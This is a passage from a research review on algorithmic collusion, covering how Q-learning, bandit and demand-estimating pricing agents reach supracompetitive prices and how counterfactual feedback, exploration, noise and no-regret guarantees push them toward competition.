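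In another test, each trained agent faced a scripted rival that began at a cooperative price and would switch to the competitive price for good if the agent undercut it. Of the 2,048 agents, 77 percent undercut the rival within four periods. This shows that the agents had no general understanding of retaliation. It does not settle whether they deterred their own training partners, since they had never met the scripted rival and could not learn during the test. Pairing frozen agents from different sessions lowered a price-based version of the profit gain from 0.67 to 0.13.

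An attempt to remove retaliation suggests that both sides are partly right. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward if the agent behaves differently after a rival's low prices than after its high ones. In the price-setting market, the penalty only partly reduced collusion. Prices fell almost to the Nash level when the researchers also gave the agents invented experiences in which undercutting was profitable and went unpunished, but those experiences had little effect without the penalty. Both retaliation and the agents' failure to discover that undercutting could be profitable seem to have kept prices high.

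One of the audit's objections applies less to agents that see only a noisy market price. The audited agents cut prices after a forced price increase, as if it were an attack. But the average agent in the noisy market produced less after a high price, as a firm trying to sustain collusion should.

The objection about better plans still applies. Under the simple rule above with k at 0.4, a firm that produces 105 units instead of 80 for one period loses money, but one that produces 82.5 gains about 144 immediately and loses only about 84 later. A test that forces a large increase would therefore show a convincing punishment, even though a small increase is profitable. An audit of the noisy market would be easy to run, because a frozen rival responds to only 37 prices. Until someone runs one, the learned price wars are evidence that Q-learners react to suspicious prices, but weaker evidence that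 this reaction keeps output down.

The modest monitoring effect does not settle whether retaliation matters either. Blurring the signal would do little harm if retaliation had been unimportant from the start. It could also do little harm if retaliation mattered, because patient firms that can interpret 70 percent of prices unambiguously could still deter a good deal of cheating.

### A learning rule that selects collusion

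Repeated-game theory usually leaves open which of many equilibria players will reach. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proves that one kind of learner ends up colluding in a noisy Cournot market, given enough memory, patience and accurate information.

Each firm in their model holds a belief about how its rivals respond to recent signals, and calculates a nearly optimal strategy against that belief. The firms keep their strategies fixed for a long stretch of play, called an epoch, and then test their beliefs against what they observed. A firm that rejects its belief draws a new one at random. A firm whose belief passes the test usually keeps it, but with probability

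ξ^f(V)

it draws a new one anyway. Here V is the discounted profit the firm expects, f is an increasing function with positive values, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. Firms that expect higher profits therefore explore less.

Firms explore less when they earn more. If ξ is 0.01, a firm with f(V) = 1 abandons a sound belief 1 percent of the time, and a firm with f(V) = 2 does so 0.01 percent of the time. The worst-off firm is therefore the most likely to upset an arrangement, so arrangements last longest when that firm does well. As ξ approaches zero, the firms spend almost all epochs in approximate equilibria that give the worst-off firm as much as possible. Competing in every period is also an equilibrium, but it does not last if a collusive equilibrium pays every firm more.

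The firms can only settle on collusion if a collusive equilibrium exists, which is why the theorem needs its other conditions. Wang and Wu construct one from a trigger strategy. The firms restrict output until a signal indicates that one of them has deviated, then produce the Nash output for as long as that signal stays in memory. Memory therefore lets the firms time the punishment, which the Q-learners could not do. It must be long enough for the profit lost during punishment to exceed the gain from cheating. In the Cournot duopoly, a firm that cheats on the monopoly output gains 1,406 once and loses 1,250 in each period of punishment, so two periods are enough for very patient firms with very accurate signals.

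The discount factor must also lie above a threshold that depends on the market. The error in the signal must almost always be smaller than half the gap between neighbouring output levels, so that firms rarely confuse one output with another. When all three conditions hold, designers can choose the learning parameters so that every long-run outcome gives each firm more than the lowest profit in the Cournot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest that equal outputs allow, which in this duopoly is the monopoly profit.

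The theorem does not cover the market with demand of 290 or 310. The theorem assumes a public signal that shows each firm's output separately, with some noise, so the signal usually identifies the cheater. A market price reflects only total output. The demand shock also moves the price 10 units from its average in every period, four times the gap between neighbouring outputs.

The learning rule is also very different from Q-learning. Wang and Wu's firms know how outputs determine profits and how the noise behaves, and use this to calculate their strategies. They must begin and end their epochs together and repeatedly restart the game to collect data, which would take considerable coordination between rivals. A Q-learner doesn't know how outputs determine profits or how the noise behaves, and it holds no explicit belief about its rival. In the standard simulations, its exploration declines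 with time regardless of what it earns, so it doesn't tend to abandon poor outcomes faster than good ones.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses standard Q-learning in price-setting markets and reaches a weaker conclusion. It gives conditions under which supracompetitive prices persist and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge. Once its agents stop exploring, they stay at whatever prices they have reached. Wang and Wu's firms never entirely stop exploring, so they can still leave a competitive outcome, although this may take longer if they explore less often.

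Longer memory also affects the two kinds of learner differently. Wang and Wu prove that remembering more signals never lowers the expected profit of the worst-off firm in the long run, because firms can always ignore the older signals. Q-learners have to learn from experience which signals to ignore, and the agents that remembered three prices earned less than those that remembered one.

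## High prices among agents that cannot see their rivals

The Q-learners in the noisy market could still raise their output when a low price suggested that a rival had raised its own. An agent that records only its own prices and profits can't respond this way, because it has no record of what its rivals did. In simulations, such agents still reach supracompetitive prices under some conditions. They learn what a price earns mostly from periods in which their rivals were making similar choices, so they misjudge what would happen if they changed their price alone. Payoff noise and exploration matter because they can break the correlation between the agents' choices.

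### Price experiments that line up

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two sellers that each use a "bandit" algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. Each option is a price. In period t, the basic version of their algorithm, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", picks the price with the highest value of

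average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The second term is a bonus for rarely used prices, so the algorithm explores without choosing at random. It treats any variation in profit that its own price doesn't explain as chance, including variation that its rival causes.

Each seller in the simulation sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and supplying a unit costs nothing. The one-shot Nash price is 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.80. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.09 units of sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 0.03 units if its rival makes the same increase. If the two prices always move together, the seller would infer from its records that demand is 0.48 − 0.3p, for which the best price is 0.80. If the two prices are unrelated, the seller estimates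 the effect of its own price correctly, and both sellers end up at 0.40 although neither takes account of a competitor. Hansen, Misra and Pai offer this calculation only as a first intuition, because UCB does not estimate a demand curve and the algorithms determine whether their prices move together.

A market with only two possible prices, 0.40 and 0.80, shows how the alignment arises. A seller earns 0.192 if both charge the high price, 0.144 if both charge the low one, 0.24 if it alone charges the low price, and nothing if it alone charges the high price. UCB begins by trying each price once. Suppose one seller starts with the low price and the other with the high price, and they then switch. Each has now earned 0.24 from the low price and nothing from the high one. Because their records are identical and UCB is deterministic except when breaking ties, the sellers make the same choice in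 every later period and never again observe what a low price earns against a high one. Their average earnings from the low price fall towards 0.144 and those from the high price rise towards 0.192, so the high price eventually looks better. Hansen, Misra and Pai prove that without noise, two such sellers always charge the same price from the third period on, and that the share of periods with the low price shrinks to zero.

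Payoff noise disrupts this process by giving the two sellers different records, so they try the high price at different times. Each finds that the high price earns nothing while the low price earns 0.144. The seller then has little reason to try the high price again, and is unlikely to do so in the same period as its rival.

The main simulations used 91 prices, 2 million periods and a tuned version of UCB, with a random shock added to each seller's profit. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the highest possible signal, 1, with the largest possible shock. The median prices over the last 1,000 periods of 500 sessions were:

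| Signal-to-noise ratio | Largest shock | Two sellers | One owner of both products | Sessions with the two sellers' prices less than 0.01 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±10 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 3% |
| 0.4 | ±2.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 7% |
| 1 | ±1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 25% |
| 2.5 | ±0.4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 54% |
| 10 | ±0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 69% |

If both sellers charge 0.75, their profit gain is about 98 percent. With the largest shocks, even the single owner had not found the monopoly price, so noise partly prevented the algorithm from learning precisely. At a ratio of 0.4, however, the single owner came close to 0.80 while competing sellers stayed at 0.48. Slow learning cannot explain that gap, so the gap supports the argument about alignment.

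Two more simulations changed the alignment directly. When both sellers charged a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise the price with the highest average profit, the median was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other immediately copied its price, prices were close to what a single owner charged. In a related setting, *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) found that bandit learners with no information about each other never collude if they keep choosing at random, always collude if they are deterministic, and sometimes collude if their randomness fades. A little randomness in how UCB breaks ties may not be enough to prevent collusion.

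Hansen, Misra and Pai also looked for the pattern in prices of 830 products on Amazon. Correlations between the top two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1. They used the flow of new customer reviews to judge how steady demand was for each product. For the quarter of products with the steadiest demand, the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but they could not see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and two sellers that buy from the same wholesaler would also change their prices together.

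### Two value tables that move together

UCB sellers align because their records match and their choices involve little randomness. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed that agents that explore randomly and independently can also become linked, an effect they called spontaneous coupling.

In their social dilemma, Alice and Bob each have two dollars and decide whether to put them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they share it equally. With g = 1.8, each gets 3.6 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8. Each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

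Each player uses a Q-learning agent without memory, which keeps one estimate for cooperating (C) and one for defecting (D). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the agents care only about the current round and that each new payoff moves the relevant estimate halfway towards it. Both agents start with estimates of 3.60 for C and 3.50 for D, and in round 1 Alice's agent explores:

| Round | Alice's agent | Bob's agent | Alice's estimates afterwards (C / D) | Bob's estimates afterwards (C / D) |
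|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 3.60 / 3.65 | 2.70 / 3.50 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 3.60 / 2.83 | 2.70 / 2.75 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 2.70 / 2.83 | 2.70 / 3.28 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2.70 / 2.41 | 2.70 / 2.64 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3.15 / 2.41 | 3.15 / 2.64 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3.38 / 2.41 | 3.38 / 2.64 |

Alice's agent discovers in round 1 that defecting earns more, and both agents soon defect. Mutual defection lowers both agents' estimates for D, while their estimates for C still partly reflect the earlier joint cooperation. After round 4, both agents have a higher estimate for C than for D, so both return to C and its estimate rises again. Neither agent has punished the other or reacted to a particular move. Cooperation lasts until exploration makes defection look better again, and the cycle repeats.

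Frequent exploration ends the cycle by correcting the outdated estimate. If an agent tried cooperating alone three more times after round 4, its estimate for C would fall from 2.70 to 1.91, below the 2 that mutual defection pays, and the agent would have no reason to return to cooperation. Exploration while both agents cooperate also keeps reminding them that defecting pays more. Banchio and Mantegazza show that only defection survives once the exploration rate ε reaches

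1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This threshold is 0.18 for g = 1.2 but 0.67 for g = 1.8, where defecting gains little and mutual cooperation yields a high payoff. An exploring agent still picks its preferred action half the time, so an agent with an exploration rate of 0.67 picks the other action in one round out of three. Below the threshold, cooperation can last, depending on the agents' starting estimates. The proof assumes that both agents start with identical estimates and that learning is a smooth process of many tiny updates. In simulations without the smooth-learning assumption, agents with ε = 0.1 cooperated much of the time when g was large, in irregular cycles.

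That result seems to conflict with the competitive prices that Hansen, Misra and Pai found when sellers explored only 1 percent of the time. The difference is probably due to how the two kinds of agent update their estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute coupling to slow updates for actions that agents rarely choose. With a fixed learning rate, an agent that rarely tries an action rarely corrects its estimate. Hansen, Misra and Pai's sellers used simple averages, so a new result changed an estimate more when the price had few earlier results. Their estimates for rarely used prices may therefore have kept up better with the rival's behaviour. Coupling also disappears when an agent can update the estimates for all its actions at once.

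A firm could choose its agent's exploration rate with this effect in mind. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) analyses a game in which two firms each pick an exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner and then collect its long-run average profit. In every equilibrium, both firms earn more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Simulations suggest that each firm picks a higher rate than would be best for the pair, because an agent that explores more discovers sooner that defecting pays and can exploit a slower rival. This competition reduces collusion without eliminating it. An exploited agent cannot see or punish a single price cut, but it eventually learns from its own low profits to stop cooperating, which gives it some protection against a persistent cheater.

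How long such cooperation can last is less certain. Conjeaud cites proofs by Dolgopolov and by Xu and Zhao about the very long-run behavior of memoryless Q-learners as exploration becomes vanishingly rare. Under ε-greedy exploration, only mutual defection survives in a prisoner's dilemma. Simulated agents can still cooperate for a long time. Agents that stop exploring, like those in *Learning to Charge More*, can stay at a high price because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. Those agents remember past prices, but no firm ever undercuts on the path used in that paper's proof, so there is nothing to punish.

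### Leaving the rival out of the demand estimate

A seller can also estimate a demand curve and calculate its best price, which is closer to how many firms set prices than Q-learning is. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study what happens when such sellers leave their rivals out of the estimate. In a symmetric market with two sellers, true demand is

d = α + βp + γr + shock

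where β is negative and γ is positive. An "oblivious" seller fits d = a + bp to its own past prices and sales. It then charges −a/(2b), the best price if that line is right, plus a small random amount for exploration. An "informed" seller includes its rival's price in the estimate.

The oblivious seller's estimate of b is, apart from limits that the researchers place on it,

β + γρ + w

Here ρ measures how much the rival's price has tended to change when the seller's price changed, and w is the chance correlation between the seller's price changes and demand shocks. If ρ is positive, the seller attributes part of the effect of its rival's price on demand to its own price, so it underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price.

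With α = 2.5, β = −1 and γ = 0.4, the Nash price is about 1.56 and the joint-monopoly price about 2.08. If demand noise has averaged out and ρ is the same for both sellers in the long run, the price settles at 2.5/(1.6 − 0.4ρ). A ρ of 0 gives the Nash price, 0.5 gives about 1.79 and 1 gives the monopoly price. A negative ρ gives a price below the Nash level, so leaving out a rival does not always favour the sellers.

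Demand noise, a form of payoff noise, enters through w. The seller can average it out by varying its price enough, but otherwise it leaves a lasting error in the estimate. Averaging out w does not remove ρ. If exploration fades and most of the past price variation comes from periods in which both prices drifted upward, more data make the seller surer of an estimate that is still wrong. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations with fading exploration, identical markets ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price or somewhere in between, depending on chance. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) had already found a similar range of outcomes without any noise or exploration.

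If both sellers keep exploring independently, the random parts of their prices eventually outweigh any shared drift, so ρ goes to zero and prices converge to the Nash level. Wu and Zeevi prove this for sufficiently strong exploration, and in their simulations prices converged even with far weaker exploration than the proof requires. Noise in demand thus has a different effect from noise in prices. Demand shocks also made prices less alike among Hansen, Misra and Pai's sellers, because UCB reacts to every shock and hardly randomises on its own, whereas Wu and Zeevi's sellers randomise their prices deliberately.

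High prices are also fragile when sellers reduce exploration at different rates. In simulations, most sessions ended above the Nash price when both sellers reduced exploration at the same rate, but prices clustered around the Nash level when one did so much more slowly than the other. The seller that varies its price more learns the true effect of its price and can respond well to its rival, while the other usually keeps earning less than it would with its best response. Each therefore has a reason to explore more than the other. If both do so indefinitely, they reach competitive prices and also lose profit from the exploration itself, because random prices are on average less profitable than the best price.

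Wu and Zeevi also compare oblivious sellers that explore indefinitely with informed sellers. In the long run, the informed sellers earn the Nash profit whether or not their rivals are informed, and the oblivious ones earn slightly less. Firms in this model therefore have a reason to track competitors' prices, and tracking leads to competition. But the comparison leaves out the case where two oblivious sellers both let exploration fade. Those sellers might earn more than the Nash profit, although neither could count on it. The informed sellers also use past prices only to estimate demand and predict their rivals' average price, so they cannot learn punishments, whereas Q-learners that can see their rivals may.

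Wu and Zeevi's conclusion is more reassuring than Conjeaud's, even though firms in both papers have a reason to explore more than their rivals. In Conjeaud's simulations, firms stop trying to out-explore each other while some collusion remains, whereas Wu and Zeevi's sellers come to explore at a constant rate and compete. The two papers use learning rules that respond differently to exploration, and neither tests the other's rule.

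### Keeping the same partner

If learning together raises prices, agents that keep meeting should end up with higher prices than agents that change partners. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, pre-registering their main hypotheses and analysis before they collected the data. They used the logit market of the 2020 baseline with 33 possible prices. Each of the four agents had a small language model attached to a Q-learning table, but the table in effect set the price.

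In each run, the agents played 8,000 rounds in 16 markets at once. They either kept the same partner throughout or were re-paired at random every 50 rounds on average. The experiment also varied whether agents could see their rival's last price and whether they could send short messages. Each of the eight combinations had five runs, for a total of 40.

In the main registered result, keeping one partner raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 0.27 (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. We can learn little about communication from the messages, because in a check on one set of runs, agents wrote almost the same text whatever was happening in the market.

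The breakdown by visibility was post hoc and not preregistered. Averaged over training, a permanent partner raised the profit gain about equally with hidden and visible rivals. At the end of training, the increase was 0.52 with hidden rivals (0.42 to 0.62) and 0.15 with visible rivals (−0.13 to 0.46, which includes zero). Agents that can see their rivals seem to reach high prices with changing partners too, but more slowly than with a permanent one.

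These differences do not mean that prices were highest when rivals were hidden. The profit gains were:

| | Visible rival, same partner | Visible rival, changing partners | Hidden rival, same partner | Hidden rival, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, average over training | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Q-learning table alone, after a million rounds | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.09 |

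In both rows, profits were lower when agents could not see their rivals, whether or not they kept the same partner. Keeping the same partner made more difference when rivals were hidden, partly because agents with changing partners did so badly in that case. Choosing prices at random would have given a profit gain of 0.38. In the main experiment, agents with hidden rivals did worse than that if their partners changed and somewhat better if they had a permanent partner.

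Hiding the rival also gave an agent fewer estimates to learn, because the agent then distinguished only four levels of its own last price instead of 16 combinations of its own and its rival's last prices. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of less information from the effect of a smaller table of estimates, which had seemed to help the Q-learners that remembered only a market price.

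The design made punishment impossible when agents could neither see their rivals nor communicate. A post hoc check of the hidden-rival runs confirmed that most of the prices agents settled on were not equilibria. In 80 percent of the situations tested for agents with permanent partners, cutting the price by four steps would have raised profit immediately and drawn no response. An audit that tests only for retaliation would miss these high prices, but one that tests for profitable price cuts would flag most of them.

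When agents could see their rivals, the evidence on punishment was inconclusive. Arslan and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues had done. They then subtracted from the rival's reaction the price cut it would have made just to maximize its immediate profit. This ordinary response accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment when the rival could detect the cut. After this correction, the registered test showed no clear effect of permanent partners on punishment, but it had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers considered important.

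### Whether coupling explains the partner effect

Arslan and colleagues chose spontaneous coupling as a candidate explanation after seeing most of the data, then tested it by recording predictions before each new analysis. These tests are exploratory and mostly used a plain Q-learning table without a language model. The table reproduced the main effect in all 25 further sets of runs, with an average increase of 0.31.

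With only two agents in the population, re-pairing cannot change anyone's partner, and the effect disappeared (a difference of −0.025, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.015). The interruptions caused by re-pairing therefore had not lowered prices by themselves. In another test, one permanent partner raised the profit gain by 0.23 compared with full re-pairing, while about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. Learning from one shared run of play thus seems to matter more than lasting relationships.

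Other results fit the theory less well. Making agents explore at least 5 percent of the time reduced the effect of a permanent partner from 0.36 to 0.26, as coupling predicts, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Partners' tables became more alike than those of other agents, but in the 25 further sets of runs, hidden-rival agents that had never met were about half as similar as partners. This means that much of the similarity did not come from learning together.

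A simpler explanation would fit many of the same results. An agent that meets several partners may learn a price that works reasonably well against their average behaviour, which may be a more competitive price. Arslan and colleagues conclude that their evidence is consistent with coupling but does not establish it. Their additional experiments with prompted language models gave mixed results and did not test coupling directly.

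Demand in this market had no random shocks, so the experiment also does not show whether payoff noise would weaken the partner effect. Hansen, Misra and Pai's results suggest that it could, by giving partners different experiences of the same prices. But a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate is slow to correct its estimates for prices it rarely uses, and noisy profits would make those corrections less reliable.

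## Agents that can work out what other choices would have earned

Agents that cannot see their rivals often keep charging high prices because they never find out what a lower price would earn. A seller that sees its rival's price can sometimes calculate this without trying the lower price. If it also knows how buyers choose between sellers, it can calculate what any price would have earned that day. This counterfactual feedback tends to make learners more competitive, whereas in the theory of monitoring, visible prices mostly help sellers collude. Some human markets became competitive because sellers imitated profitable rivals, but here the agent evaluates its own options.

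### An example with three prices

Suppose two sellers can charge 10, 6 or 4 for a product that costs nothing to supply. Two customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, or one from each seller if the prices are equal. A seller's profit is then:

| Own price | Rival charges 10 | Rival charges 6 | Rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

In the only one-shot equilibrium, both sellers charge 4. Suppose that both start at 10 and care only about current profit. They estimate that the three prices earn 10, 6 and 4, which is what each earned when both sellers charged it. If each seller updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, another period at 10 confirms that estimate, so without exploration both keep charging 10.

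Now let each seller see the other's price and move all three estimates halfway towards what those prices would have earned:

| Period | Both charge | Estimates afterwards (10 / 6 / 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.00 / 9.00 / 6.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.00 / 10.50 / 7.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.00 / 8.25 / 7.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.50 / 7.13 / 7.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.25 / 3.56 / 5.88 |

Both sellers reach the competitive price in the fifth period and stay there, although neither has ever experimented with undercutting the other.

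Counterfactual feedback should also make learning less sensitive to payoff noise. If half as many customers turn up one day, every profit in the first table halves, but the ranking of the prices stays the same. A seller that compares prices within that day can still tell that 6 would have beaten 10, while one that compares today's profit at 6 with yesterday's profit at 10 might conclude the opposite. Signal noise would harm learning more, because a seller that misreads its rival's 4 as a 10 will also misjudge which price was best.

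### Updating one price or all of them

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared the two ways of updating in a winner-takes-all market like this one. Each unit cost 2 to supply, buyers would pay up to 10, and the sellers had 100 prices to choose from. The one-shot Nash price was 2.03 or 2.13. The agents were Q-learners that had no memory of past prices and gave no weight to future profit, so they could not punish each other. Their initial profit estimates were between 10 and 20, higher than any profit they could earn, so they tried many prices before settling.

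When agents updated only the price they had charged, they took up to 4,600 periods to settle. The median final price over 100 sessions was 8.34, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 79 percent, and the lowest was 5.06. When agents updated all prices, every session ended at 2.13 after about 105 periods.

In one session, a high price became permanent. Both sellers ended at 8.89 and earned about 3.45 each per period. Either could have earned 6.79 by cutting its price to 8.79, the next price down. But each had tried 8.79 earlier, when its rival often charged even less, and its estimate of what that price would earn had fallen below 3.45. Neither seller charged 8.79 again, so neither corrected its estimate.

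Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, prove that this difference is general when agents give no weight to the future. If agents update all prices correctly, they can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. If they update only the price they charged, they can settle at any available price, depending on their initial estimates. Extra exploration was a poor substitute for counterfactual feedback. Even when agents were still choosing at random about 40 percent of the time after 10,000 periods, the median final price was 4.15. Adding competitors lowered prices more, to a median of 2.84 with three sellers and 2.03 with five.

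Even when rivals' prices are hidden, a seller can get some counterfactual feedback if its software draws the right conclusions from its own sales. If it sold a unit at 5, it would also have sold one at 4, and if it sold nothing at 5, it would have sold nothing at 6. Agents that used only this reasoning ended between 2.03 and 3.84, with a median of 2.13. The improvement was smaller under logit demand.

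### Telling bidders what would have won

Auctions offer a practical way to let agents work out what other choices would have earned, because the auctioneer decides what bidders learn. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two memoryless Q-learners bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a second-price auction the winner pays the loser's bid, and in a first-price auction it pays its own. Both formats have a one-shot equilibrium in which both bid 0.95. The second-price bidders reached it, and the auctioneer's average revenue was 0.95. In the first-price auction, average revenue was 0.24.

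The researchers attribute the gap to what a winning bidder learns. In a first-price auction, the winner does best by bidding just above its rival, so it has a reason to lower any bid that wins by a wide margin. A second-price winner gains nothing by bidding less, because the loser's bid sets the price. When the researchers biased bidders toward trying lower bids, bids fell below the equilibrium in both formats. Restricting exploration to neighbouring bids hardly changed the results.

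Low bids then persist through a process like spontaneous coupling. Suppose both agents bid 0.30, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One discovers that a bid of 0.35 always wins and earns 0.65. The other starts losing and eventually moves to 0.35 too, after which each earns 0.325 on average. Their estimates for 0.30 still reflect the time when they both bid 0.30, so they tend to return to that bid.

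In another version, the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won, and they used this to update their estimates for every bid. A bidder could work out that, against a rival bid of 0.35, bidding 0.30 would earn nothing and bidding 0.40 would earn 0.60. Bids rose to about 0.90. At that level, bidders gain nothing by outbidding each other, because winning half the auctions at 0.90 and winning all of them at 0.95 both earn 0.05 on average. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager display-advertising auctions from the second-price to the first-price format.

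Later simulations suggest that these large differences depend on the set-up. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low first-price bids depended on the settings of the learners' Q-values, and that bids were much higher when a Q-learner faced a different algorithm. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) varied ten features of the auctions and the Q-learning bidders together. Auction format had no significant effect on revenue overall, and first-price auctions brought in 0.819 on average. The difference between formats was larger with fewer bidders. Extra information raised revenue slightly.

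### What regret guarantees rule out

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by choosing differently. External regret is how much more it would have earned by charging the best single price in every period, given the prices its rival actually set. Swap regret allows more detailed corrections, such as replacing every price of 10 with a price of 6 and leaving other prices unchanged. An algorithm has a no-regret guarantee if its average regret per period shrinks to zero.

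In the three-price market, sellers can reach a profit gain of 50 percent with no external regret and still have swap regret. Suppose both charge 10 in odd periods and 4 in even ones, so each earns 7 on average. Always charging 10 would have earned a seller 5, and always charging 6 or always charging 4 would have earned it 6, so neither has external regret. But either seller would have earned 8 by replacing each 10 with a 6 and keeping the 4s, so both have swap regret.

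In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of this result for winner-takes-all markets in which sellers have equal costs. Two sellers with no external regret can sustain high prices, although particular algorithms with this guarantee may not. If both sellers have no swap regret, each ends up earning at most the margin from a single price step above cost. If only one of them does, high prices remain possible under some demand conditions. With three or more sellers, two with no swap regret are enough to drive prices down.

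*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) shows that a weaker requirement than no swap regret is enough to prevent collusion in the logit market. A domination-avoiding agent almost never makes a choice if some other choice would have earned more in nearly every period so far. Two such agents eventually spend almost all their time within two price steps of the Nash price. Domination-avoiding algorithms include all those with no swap regret and also "mean-based" ones, which rarely choose an action whose average payoff has been clearly worse than another's. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) proves that mean-based algorithms converge to the Nash price or one next to it under winner-takes-all, linear and logit demand. In their experiments, high prices persisted only when a few sellers all used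 the same version of UCB or Q-learning.

These guarantees do not require sellers to see their rivals' prices. Exp3, a mean-based algorithm, learns only from its own profits. It chooses prices at random and divides each profit by the probability of choosing that price. A profit of 12 from a price it charges 5 percent of the time therefore counts as 240. Over many periods, these scaled-up profits average what the price would have earned if the algorithm had charged it every time. But they vary far more than direct calculations would, so Exp3 needs much more data.

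### How long competition takes to arrive

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) measures how long learners take to reach competitive prices, as a benchmark for its work on language models. The researchers paired seven standard algorithms in every combination, including each with itself, in a winner-takes-all market with 21 prices. Three of the algorithms used the rival's price to calculate what every price would have earned. The researchers ran each of the 28 pairings ten times for 10 million periods and recorded when prices became competitive and stayed so.

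| Algorithms in the pair that calculate every price's profit | Time to reach competitive prices |
|---|---|
| Both | Within the first 10,000 periods |
| One | Median of 50,000 periods |
| Neither | Median of 600,000 periods, and up to several million |

For sellers that reprice every minute, 10,000 periods is about a week and 600,000 is more than a year. Buyers could therefore overpay for a long time even if prices are certain to become competitive eventually. The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the algorithms also differ in other ways, but the results agree with those of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who changed only the updating rule.

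By the end, 25 of the 28 pairings were competitive. Two UCB sellers stayed close to the highest possible price, as expected from the earlier work on aligned experiments. UCB also kept prices somewhat high against PPO, a reinforcement learner that maximises cumulative reward. The third exception was PPO against weighted fictitious play, which calculates the best response to its rival's recent prices. One seller with full counterfactual feedback is therefore not always enough to make prices competitive. PPO may have learned to steer an opponent whose responses were predictable, though Bichler and colleagues did not test this.

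### When sellers also remember and look ahead

External and swap regret treat the rival's prices as fixed. They ignore the possibility that a price cut today would have changed what the rival charged tomorrow. Asker and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with agents that remembered both sellers' last prices and had a discount factor of 0.95. They reduced the number of available prices to 25, which made the highest one-shot Nash price 2.51. The median final prices were:

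| What the agent updates | No memory, current profit only | Remembers last prices, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Other prices too, knowing only that demand slopes down | 2.13 | 7.50 |
| All prices, using the rival's price | 2.13 | 6.25 |

Counterfactual feedback still lowered prices, but the prices of agents that had it ended about halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price of 10. Adding a third seller reduced these agents' median price from 6.25 to 3.34. Among agents that updated only the price they charged, adding a third seller reduced the median only from 10.00 to 9.17.

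The feedback is less effective here because a rival's price reveals only what a cut would have earned today. Suppose the sellers in the three-price market remember past prices and have a discount factor of 0.95. Charging 10 for ever is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. A seller knows that cutting its price to 6 would earn 12 today, but it would then be in the state of having just undercut its rival. If it values that state at 150, the cut is worth only 12 + 0.95 × 150 = 154.5, so it keeps charging 10. It would cut only if it valued that state at more than about 198. Unless it undercuts, it can't find out whether its estimate of 150 is right. The estimate may be low because the rival would retaliate, or only because of a few bad periods early in training.

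Memory alone does not make agents collude. Nisan and Zerah prove that agents still compete if they run a separate domination-avoiding learner for each situation they remember. Their theorem does not cover Q-learning, because a Q-learning agent can accept a lower profit now in return for a higher one later. The proof by Asker and colleagues also covers agents with memory, as long as they give no weight to the future.

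The Q-learners in the 2020 baseline used the rival's price only as memory, so they could learn to punish a price cut but could not calculate what a cut of their own would have earned. Asker and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a commercial pricing algorithm to update its estimate only for the price it charged, because doing so would ignore information useful to the firm.

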